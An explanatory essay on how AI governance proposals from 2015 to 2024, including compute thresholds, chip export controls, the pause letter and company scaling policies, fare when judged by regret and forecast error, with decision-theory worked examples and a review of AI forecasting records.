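# How past AI governance proposals would have fared: regret and forecast error, 2015 to 2024

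## What was proposed between 2015 and 2024, and what did each proposal take for granted?

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company policies and informal norms meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Between 2015 and 2024, researchers, campaigners, companies and governments proposed most of the ideas that legislators still debate. These included a ban on autonomous weapons, limits on chip exports, a halt to training the largest models, legal duties that apply once a training run reaches a given size, licences for developers, and company promises to withhold models found to be dangerous.

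Each proposal relied on a forecast, whether or not its backers wrote one down. Proposing a six-month halt means assuming that six months is long enough to achieve something, and writing a threshold of 10^26 operations into a legal order means assuming that models below it will stay fairly harmless for as long as the order lasts. By December 2026, enough has happened to check such assumptions. A proposal's forecast error is the gap between what it assumed about the future and what happened. Its regret is roughly how much worse it did than the best choice then available. Working out either requires knowing who proposed what and on what assumption, which in turn requires understanding a few technical terms.

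### How developers make and run a large model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct words more likely. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained this way on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

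Later training stages turn that general knowledge into useful behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule or a human rater grades the attempts, and the software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. For example, the model might write a hundred solutions to a programming exercise that has automatic tests. If four solutions pass every test, the update makes solutions like those four more likely. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, these later stages need far less computation than pre-training. That was a fair description of the models lawmakers were considering in 2023, and several of the proposals below work well only if it stays true.

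Once the developer releases the model, people send it requests, and computing the answers is called inference. One answer costs almost nothing compared with a training run, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people. According to the same article, the total cost of inference can exceed the training cost by several orders of magnitude.

### What training compute measures, and what it misses

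A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.4. Training compute is the number of these steps used to train a model. The article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed.

As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the number of operations (FLOP) in pre-training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short words or parts of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in several laws and bills. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years for that, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would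 need nearly four months.

Regulators like to use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it afterwards, and only a handful of rich organisations can afford a large amount. It is also a rough guide to a model's abilities. As compute, data and parameters grow together, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then scores jumped. A compute threshold therefore relies on a loose correlation, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends it only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

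There is no agreed way to count training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The total under the EU's AI Act also includes compute used for anything meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) and generating artificial training data.

Two further processes weaken the link between compute and ability. The first is rising algorithmic efficiency, as better training methods and data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. According to research that the article cites, the gain for language models is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take one sixteenth as much, about 6 × 10^24, in three years. A developer could then build an equally capable model without triggering a rule that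 applies above 10^25 FLOP, let alone 10^26.

In distillation, the other process, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a small firm gives a leading model 100,000 mathematics problems, saves the worked solutions, and trains a model of 7 billion parameters to reproduce them. If the solutions total a billion tokens, the extra training takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of 10^26, in addition to the compute already used to train the small model. The small model won't match the leading model at everything, but it can gain a good part of the leading model's skill at mathematics without anyone repeating that model's training run.

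### 2015 to 2019: asking a small field to hold back

The early proposals contained no compute figures. They depended on states or researchers agreeing not to do something, and their forecasts were about timing and imitation.

AI and robotics researchers announced the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, hosted the letter. It called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". Unusually, the letter stated its forecasts explicitly. It predicted that deployment would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pressed ahead. It also predicted that the weapons would become cheap and widespread, including on the black market, because they need no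 rare materials.

No ban followed. The latest attempt ended on 21 November 2026, when a UN review conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from powers including the United States and Russia, under a rule that lets any of the 128 member states block a decision. The states gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The evidence on the forecasts is thinner. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflict zones but not widely deployed. If the activists are right, the signatories were roughly right about feasibility but expected widespread use too early.

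OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, published its Charter in 2018. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said it worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

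The Charter refers to a race explicitly, but its other assumptions have to be inferred: that a laboratory can tell from outside how close a rival is, that it can judge the rival's values, and that it will still want to step aside once it has investors and customers. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, points out that the company's new principles of April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. The 2018 text, including that clause, was still on OpenAI's website two months later, so the promise had been neither withdrawn nor repeated. The new principles are vaguer. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

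GPT-2 was the first real trial of holding a model back. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, and released a much smaller one. It then released larger versions in steps while sharing the biggest with selected partners. OpenAI forecast that misuse would grow with model size and that a delay would provide useful time, even though it conceded at the outset that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the work. They did so quickly, and OpenAI's timeline of those months includes GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

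When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Survey respondents had also rated the largest version's text as barely more credible than that of the version half its size (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale). In 2026 Altman called the original worry misplaced, but said the episode had taught the company to release models gradually. Altman has an interest in that verdict, and the absence of misuse during a staged release is weak evidence about what would have happened in an immediate one.

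### October 2022 onwards: chips and training runs

The first binding measure on the list was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It requires a licence to send certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to China. Officials review most applications under a "presumption of denial". The bureau justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance, and that advanced chips made this possible.

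It required a licence to ship a physical item, which assumed, without saying so, that computing power stays where the chips are. But a customer can rent a chip in another country over the internet. Four years later the US government moved to close that gap. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule on sales to third-party data centres abroad, with licences now required for five more countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the new rules also restrict remote access to advanced chips and servers.

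In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, also wanted regulators to track large pools of computing power. They agreed with an earlier OpenAI remark that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of training compute, and said that point had come.

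Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing and adopting shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter does not argue that six months would be enough, and its words "at least" leave open that it might not be. The proposal also assumed that larger models are more powerful ones. The letter refers to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) has "larger than GPT-4". In early 2023 most readers would have taken the two as the same thing, but efficiency gains and distillation can make a smaller model more powerful than a larger one, so a pause on larger models is a different policy from a pause on more powerful ones. No leading laboratory announced a pause. By September, prominent signatories were calling for regulation instead, according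 to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023).

Licensing had supporters inside the industry as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license work above a certain level of capability. In October the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. A licensing agency has to know in advance which projects need a licence and be able to find them. Both are easier if few organisations can build a dangerous model.

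Governments used training compute to answer the first of those questions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would at first have covered models above 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model. The small firm's model in the distillation example falls far below both of the bill's thresholds.

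Campaigners for international treaties proposed much lower compute thresholds than the American figure of 10^26 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed a global cap on training compute in 2023, chose 10^21 FLOP, while other proposals started at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. The American figure is 100,000 times the lowest of these, which suggests that the proposers disagreed about where danger begins and how much room to leave for efficiency gains. Miotti and Wasil's cap is one twentieth of the compute at which early GPT-3 versions began to manage arithmetic, so it would have applied to existing models that had done no catastrophic harm. But it also left more room for efficiency gains. If efficiency doubled every nine months, it would take about twelve years before a run of 10^21 FLOP could match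 what 10^26 FLOP achieved at the start.

The threshold proposals made some allowance for efficiency. Miotti and Wasil wanted states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and the executive order, the AI Act and SB 1047 each gave a named body the power to revise the figure. These proposals took for granted that someone would use that power in time. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that regulators revisit a threshold every couple of months, but few agencies review anything that often.

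The companies' own policies did not use a compute threshold as their main test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both consist largely of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous capability, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, the company must have specified safeguards in place before going further. This approach avoids guessing how much compute makes a model dangerous, but it depends on tests finding the capability before users do. Scholefield and colleagues describe such testing as immature, and cite the UK's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The policies also depend on a company keeping a promise that puts it at a disadvantage while its rivals press on,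 and OpenAI's Charter is an awkward precedent for that.

### The proposals and their forecasts by date

In the table, "stated" means that the document itself makes the forecast, and "inferred" means that the proposal makes little sense without it. Five of the eleven rows (the pause letter, the executive order, the global cap, SB 1047 and the AI Act) assume that the models to worry about will be the ones with the largest training runs. The chip rule depends on a similar assumption. These proposals are therefore not independent bets, because an error in the shared assumption would weaken all of them.

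| Date | Proposal | Request or rule | Adopted? What happened | Forecast it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter | Ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | No. UN experts have until the end of 2028 to draft a text | Feasible "within years, not decades"; cheap and ubiquitous later (stated) |
| 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | Stop competing with a safety-minded project close to AGI, and assist it | Yes, by OpenAI. Its 2026 principles omit the promise | A late-stage race (stated); laboratories can see who is two years away (inferred) |
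| Feb. to Nov. 2019 | Staged release of GPT-2 | Publish small versions first and study misuse | Yes. OpenAI released the full model after nine months | Delay buys time despite imitators (stated); misuse grows with size (stated) |
| Oct. 2022 | US chip export controls | Licence for advanced chips to China, with denial as the norm | Yes. In force; extended in Nov. 2026 to data centres abroad | Advanced chips enable military AI (stated); computing power stays where the chips are (inferred) |
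| March 2023 | Pause letter, with support for limits on compute growth | Six months or more without training anything beyond GPT-4 | No. No leading laboratory announced a pause | Larger models bring unpredictable new abilities (stated); six months is enough to agree on safety rules (inferred) |
| May to Oct. 2023 | Licensing proposals | Government permission for the most capable systems | No. Congress passed no licensing law | Dangerous projects are few and recognisable in advance (inferred) |
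| From Sept. 2023 | Company scaling policies | Stated safeguards once tests show a stated capability | Yes, by the companies, which have since revised them | Tests reveal danger in time; companies keep costly promises (inferred) |
| Oct. 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports on models above 10^26 FLOP | Yes. President Trump revoked it in Jan. 2025 | Dangerous models will need very large training runs (inferred) |
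| Nov. 2023 | Global compute cap (Miotti and Wasil) | Treaty limit at 10^21 FLOP, with yearly review | No | Efficiency gains will require revision (stated); states can agree and verify (inferred) |
| Feb. 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Safety duties for models above 10^26 FLOP | No. The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it | Danger follows the size of a training run or of a later modification (inferred) |
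| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Extra duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Yes. In force | Total compute before release tracks systemic risk; officials update the line in time (inferred) |

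## How can a policy that was never adopted be judged in hindsight?

Five of the eleven proposals in the table above, including the 2023 pause and California's SB 1047, never took effect, so an evaluator has to estimate what each would have done and compare that with the alternatives. For the six that did take effect, the evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without them. Judging what Executive Order 14110 achieved, for example, requires estimating how the nearly fifteen months it was in force would have gone if it had not been issued.

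Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain, has a standard way of making such comparisons. It makes it easier to see whether two people who disagree about the pause disagree about the facts, the odds, or how cautious a government should be, though it doesn't supply the missing facts.

### Regret in a worked example

Suppose a decision maker takes an action a, and the world turns out to be in state s. Let V(a, s) be the value of that action in that state, counting everything the decision maker cares about. The regret of the action is then

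R(a, s) = max V(a′, s) − V(a, s),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ that were available. In words, regret is the best value anyone could have obtained in that state, minus the value of what the decision maker did. It is zero for the action that turns out best and positive for any that does worse. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describe it as a comparison that people in the future might make, between the result they live with and the one their predecessors would have chosen with perfect foresight.

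Here is an example with invented numbers. In 2023 a legislature is choosing between no rule on large AI models, a fixed compute threshold, and a threshold that officials can adjust. Algorithmic efficiency may improve slowly, so that dangerous models still need enormous training runs and a fixed threshold catches most of them. It may improve fast, so that developers can soon build such models below the threshold. Or capabilities may stall, in which case there is little danger and any rule wastes money. The table gives each option's loss in each future, meaning the harm from AI plus the cost of the rule, in arbitrary units, with regret in brackets.

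| Option | Slow efficiency gains | Fast efficiency gains | Capability stall | Largest regret | Expected loss if a stall is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 (4) | 9 (5) | 0 (0) | 5 | 1.5 |
| Fixed threshold | 2 (0) | 8 (4) | 3 (3) | 4 | 3.4 |
| Adjustable threshold | 3 (1) | 4 (0) | 3 (3) | 3 | 3.1 |

An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss in the same column. Under fast gains, the smallest loss is 4, so having no rule, with a loss of 9, has a regret of 5. Under slow gains, the adjustable threshold does slightly worse than the fixed one because the legislature has to pay people to review it.

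Once the future has arrived, only the column for that future matters. If gains turn out to be fast, the adjustable threshold was the best choice and having no rule was the worst. But the legislature has to choose before it knows which column will apply, so it needs a way to combine them.

### Two decision rules, two verdicts

One way to judge such a policy is by minimax regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) traces this rule to *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951). The planner finds the largest regret of each option and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, the largest regrets are 5, 4 and 3, so the planner picks the adjustable threshold.

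Minimax regret appeals to planners because it doesn't require probabilities. It also suits public bodies, because a fixed procedure protects officials from suspicion of favouritism when a decision moves money between firms. Britain's National Grid uses it as part of its yearly choice of which network projects to start. If planners minimised the worst loss instead, one disastrous future in which every option does badly would determine their choice, even if the options barely differed there. For AI policy, that might be a future in which a foreign military project causes a catastrophe whatever the legislature does. Losses in that future would be large, but regret would be small because no other policy would have done much better.

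The other common approach is to minimize expected loss, which is the sum of the losses in each future weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the legislature thinks a stall is 80% likely and each of the other two futures is 10% likely. Having no rule then has the lowest expected loss, at 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5, compared with 3.4 for the fixed threshold and 3.1 for the adjustable one. This reverses the earlier recommendation, even though the options and losses are the same. So anyone who calls the veto of a bill right or wrong in hindsight is relying on a decision rule as well as on facts, and should say which rule they are using.

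Averaging the regrets instead of the losses would not settle the dispute, because it subtracts the same amount from every option (0.6 here) and does not change their ranking. Anderson and Zachary show that this is true in general.

Lempert and colleagues offer a more useful approach, which is to ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. If the legislature splits the remaining probability evenly between slow and fast gains, "no rule" has the lowest expected loss only when the chance of a stall is above four in seven, or about 57%. The question is then whether a sensible person in 2023 could have thought a stall clearly more likely than not, and nobody has to defend a figure of exactly 80%.

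Climate economists have compared decision rules in this way using far more detailed models. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the economy and the climate, found the best emissions policy for each, and tested each policy in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. A policy that treats the models as equally likely and maximises average welfare reaches zero nearly thirty years later. The main reason for the difference is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, about four times the regret of emitting the same amount too little.

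The candidate with the smallest average regret also reaches zero by 2050, although averaging regret and averaging welfare should rank the same options identically. Rennels and colleagues drew up the equal-weights policy separately from the 100 candidates, so some of the thirty-year gap may come from how they set up the comparison. The asymmetry between the regrets of the two mistakes is the part that carries over to AI. In the invented table, a needless threshold during a stall has a regret of 3, while having no rule during fast gains has a regret of 5. If those figures were swapped, minimax regret would favor the opposite choice.

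People also disagree about what counts as a loss, and an analyst can include that disagreement in the table. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) compared 43 climate policies across 42 combinations of a climate model and a discount rate. The discount rate determines how much less a cost matters for each year it lies in the future, and the dispute about it is partly ethical. The analysis pointed to a fairly low rate of 2% a year. A similar analysis of AI policies might calculate every loss twice, once giving great weight to a small chance of catastrophe and once giving more weight to the medical and economic benefits that a rule would delay.

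### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Three futures are too few for a real decision. Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty, where analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results. Analysts start with hundreds to millions of futures, then test a plan by having a computer search for futures in which it has high regret. They change or replace the plan and search again. A plan is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and value systems. Lempert and colleagues also advise including a wide variety of futures, because including an implausible one harms the analysis less than omitting one that matters.

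A stress test of the adjustable threshold would include ways it could fail, such as officials never adjusting it. If efficiency gains are fast and the agency leaves the figure alone, the loss might be 9, made up of 8 for an outdated fixed threshold and 1 for reviewers who changed nothing. That loss is large, but the regret is only 1 because the best alternative would still have lost 8. The legislature would therefore have little reason to go back to a fixed threshold or to no rule, but good reason to look for a fourth option, such as a figure that changes on a set schedule.

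Several recent works support this approach to AI policy. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) explicitly recommends robust decision making. It argues that relying on contested forecasts leads either to gridlock, because the parties can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfident plans that fail when the future turns out differently. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also treats AI regulation as a case of deep uncertainty, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that sound public governance can't depend on a single forecast of progress up to 2030. The method still requires judgement. Lempert and colleagues concede that few plans do well in every future, and that somebody must eventually decide which futures and values to weigh less. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*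 (Lempert, 2025) puts more emphasis on discussion as a way for experts, officials and the public to reason together when they disagree.

### How an option nobody wants can change the answer

Under minimax regret, adding an option no one would choose can change which option wins. This defect is well known, and it is serious for anyone judging the past. Suppose a lobbyist adds a fourth option to the table, a crash programme of subsidies for AI companies, with losses of 20 under slow gains, 20 under fast gains and −3 in a stall. The negative loss is a gain, because the subsidies do some good if progress would otherwise stop. The programme's largest regret is 18, so no one would choose it. But the best result in a stall is now −3 instead of 0, which adds 3 to every other option's regret in that column. The largest regrets become 5 for having no rule and 6 for either threshold, so "no rule" now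 wins, though nothing about AI or thresholds has changed.

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one future, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable extra option. The rule can also lead a planner who compares options two at a time to prefer the second to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third. They also show that a decision rule based on regret is unaffected by irrelevant options only if it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

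The same problem arises in hindsight, though less obviously. SB 1047 would have had enormous regret compared with a worldwide treaty that every state obeys and inspectors can verify, and so would everything else on the list, but no such treaty was available in 2024. The remedy is to fix the list of alternatives first and restrict it to options that had been proposed and that a government or company could plausibly have carried out at the time. An extra option can change the ranking of the others only if it is better than all of them in at least one future, so those are the additions to check.

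The choice of futures matters just as much. When a planner sets a single number, such as a compute threshold, Anderson and Zachary's results imply that at most two futures determine the minimax-regret answer, however many are on the list. This holds under fairly mild conditions on the shape of the losses. A planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of extreme cases. Lempert and colleagues add that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, which is a concern in AI policy because some of the futures under discussion involve human extinction.

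Savage came to think poorly of minimax rules. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists them among "ill-founded" devices and favours personal probabilities, meaning each person's own degrees of belief. But nobody can check such a probability for an event that happens once. As the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff pointed out, if someone says there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s, no one can prove them wrong. The sensible course is to use both minimax and personal probabilities. The verdict is fairly secure if the two agree. If they disagree, an evaluator can still say how likely the crucial event, such as a stall, would have to be for the answer to change.

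### Hindsight, outcomes and luck

Whichever rule an evaluator uses, knowing what happened can bias the judgment, because people tend to overrate how predictable an event was once they know it occurred (hindsight bias). In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read short accounts of obscure events, including the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read no ending, while others were told that one of the four outcomes had occurred, often falsely. Among English-speaking students, the average estimate for a British victory was 34% for those given no ending and 57% for those told that the British had won. Over all the events, reading an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Other students, asked to answer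 as if they didn't know the ending, still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know.

Attempts to replicate the original hindsight bias experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. The effect is probably real, but the original experiment is weaker evidence for it than its fame suggests.

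Outcome bias is the related mistake of rating a decision by how it turned out, even when you know exactly what odds the decision maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

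In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants read about a classmate who gambled on their behalf, drawing first from a deck with an unknown share of winning cards and then from an ordinary one. Switching decks makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a losing card is evidence that the unknown deck is a poor one. Yet when the classmate had won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the classmate choose again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

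Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, or when there is a series of similar decisions to learn from. The first condition applies to some proposals from 2015 to 2024 more than others. AI companies knew things about their own models that outsiders did not, so when a company's safety promise fails, the failure is some evidence that the company promised carelessly. An open letter's reasons are public, so an evaluator can assess them directly.

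The invented table helps to separate a bad decision from bad luck. A legislator who believed a stall was 80% likely, chose to have no rule, and then saw efficiency improve fast would have a regret of 5, the largest in the table. The choice followed correctly from the belief, so any fault lies in the 80% estimate. The legislator was unlucky if the evidence at the time supported that estimate, but made a bad decision if the evidence pointed clearly the other way, even if a stall had then occurred. A second legislator, who put the chance of a stall at 30% and split the rest evenly, would also have decided badly by choosing no rule, whether or not a stall followed, because the expected loss was 5.25, compared with 3.35 for the adjustable threshold.

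*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct earlier points of view might work. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest reanalysing a decision from the position of the person who made it. For AI policy, that means reading what people wrote before the outcome, such as the forecasts in the proposals and the objections critics raised.

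### The world in which the policy passed

The hardest objection is that an analyst can look up what happened without the policy but has to guess what would have happened with it. The policy would also have changed the trend that the analyst is using to judge it. Anderson and Zachary set this difficulty aside in their mathematics by assuming that the planner's decision doesn't affect the futures, though they note that real decisions can raise the probability of the outcomes that suit them.

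AI rules may undermine themselves. A threshold at 10^26 FLOP gives companies a reason to get more out of smaller training runs, so it could speed up the efficiency gains that make it obsolete. Suppose that without a rule the chances of slow gains, fast gains and a stall are 40%, 40% and 20%. The expected loss with no rule is then 6.0. A fixed threshold that left those chances unchanged would reduce the expected loss to 4.6. But if the threshold pushed developers towards efficiency and changed the chances to 20%, 60% and 20%, the expected loss would be 5.8, and most of the benefit would be gone. A policy could also slow efficiency gains, for instance if a pause scared off investors and slowed research of every kind.

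An evaluator can limit the guesswork by working in stages. Working out which known models a rule would have covered is a fairly simple calculation, assuming developers didn't react to the rule. Estimating how they would have reacted is harder, but similar rules that did take effect, such as the EU's AI Act and Executive Order 14110, offer comparisons. Company policies also show what developers do when only their own promises bind them. Estimating how the reaction would have affected the world is the most speculative stage, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If a proposal looks good at both ends of the range, or bad at both, not knowing exactly what would have happened matters less.

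### Five questions for each proposal

Few of the old proposals left enough evidence to fill in a full table of losses, but five questions cover most of what it would need. The first four are about a proposal's regret, and the fifth is about how much blame or credit its supporters and opponents deserve.

1. Whom would it have covered? A rule can only change the behaviour of the developers, models or chips that it reaches. Coverage is usually the easiest point to check, and low coverage weakens every later claim about benefits.
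2. What would it have delayed or prevented? A delay has value only if somebody would have used the time, so the answer has to include what laboratories and governments would have done with it.
3. What would it have cost? The bill includes compliance and enforcement, benefits that people would have received later or not at all, and any advantage handed to rivals outside the rule.
4. Could it be corrected? If officials can revise or repeal a rule quickly, a wrong forecast does less damage. It matters whether they were likely to do so, as well as whether the law allowed it.
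5. What was knowable at the time? This depends on the evidence and arguments that were available before the outcome. A proposal may have failed because of a development that hardly anyone expected, or because of one that its critics had described in detail.

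## How did the actual course of AI differ from what was forecast?

Judging what people could have known requires forecasts written and dated before the outcome. Many survive in surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and company statements. AI improved on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge faster than most of these forecasts predicted, while robotics, effects on jobs and misuse developed more slowly than some predicted.

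### Test scores beat most forecasts

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The median forecasts had AI outperforming people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. The researchers also gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. The essay forecast was too late, since ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022.

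That last date has proved unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that it was 2047 in the 2023 survey, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the answer was 2116. The two scenarios are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that such dates depend heavily on the wording of the question.

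Short-range forecasts are easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which paid forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in a much larger tournament.

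| Test | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% correct by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% correct by June 2022 | 67.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | By 2025: 2.3% likely (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |

The MATH error was the worst of these. The forecasters had expected a score of about 50% in 2025, but AI reached it three years early. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), results on such tests fell in the far tail of forecasters' distributions, so forecasters were overconfident and also underestimated the pace of progress.

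It is harder to say whom a government should have listened to. According to that review, superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) were the least accurate in Steinhardt's contest, and Steinhardt's own predictions were among the most accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that experts did even worse than the forecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall in the 2022 tournament. That tournament had 169 participants, but only 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by the time of that assessment, and several of those concerned energy or weapons, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

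Extending past trends would not have been a reliable way to forecast progress either. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and many people concluded that real progress was years away. OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% that December.

These surprises have not persuaded most forecasters that the largest changes are close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. They may be right, because doing well on a test is very different from doing all the work of a profession. But forecasters have a record of underestimating test scores, so their forecasts of anything that depends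 on those scores deserve some doubt.

### Some forecasts were too fast

The median forecast in the 2016 survey was that a robot would fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no such robot existed then. Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. Software did become good at reading scans, but radiologists do much more than that, and hospitals change slowly.

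OpenAI, in its staged release of GPT-2, and the signatories of the autonomous weapons letter also seem to have expected widespread harm too soon.

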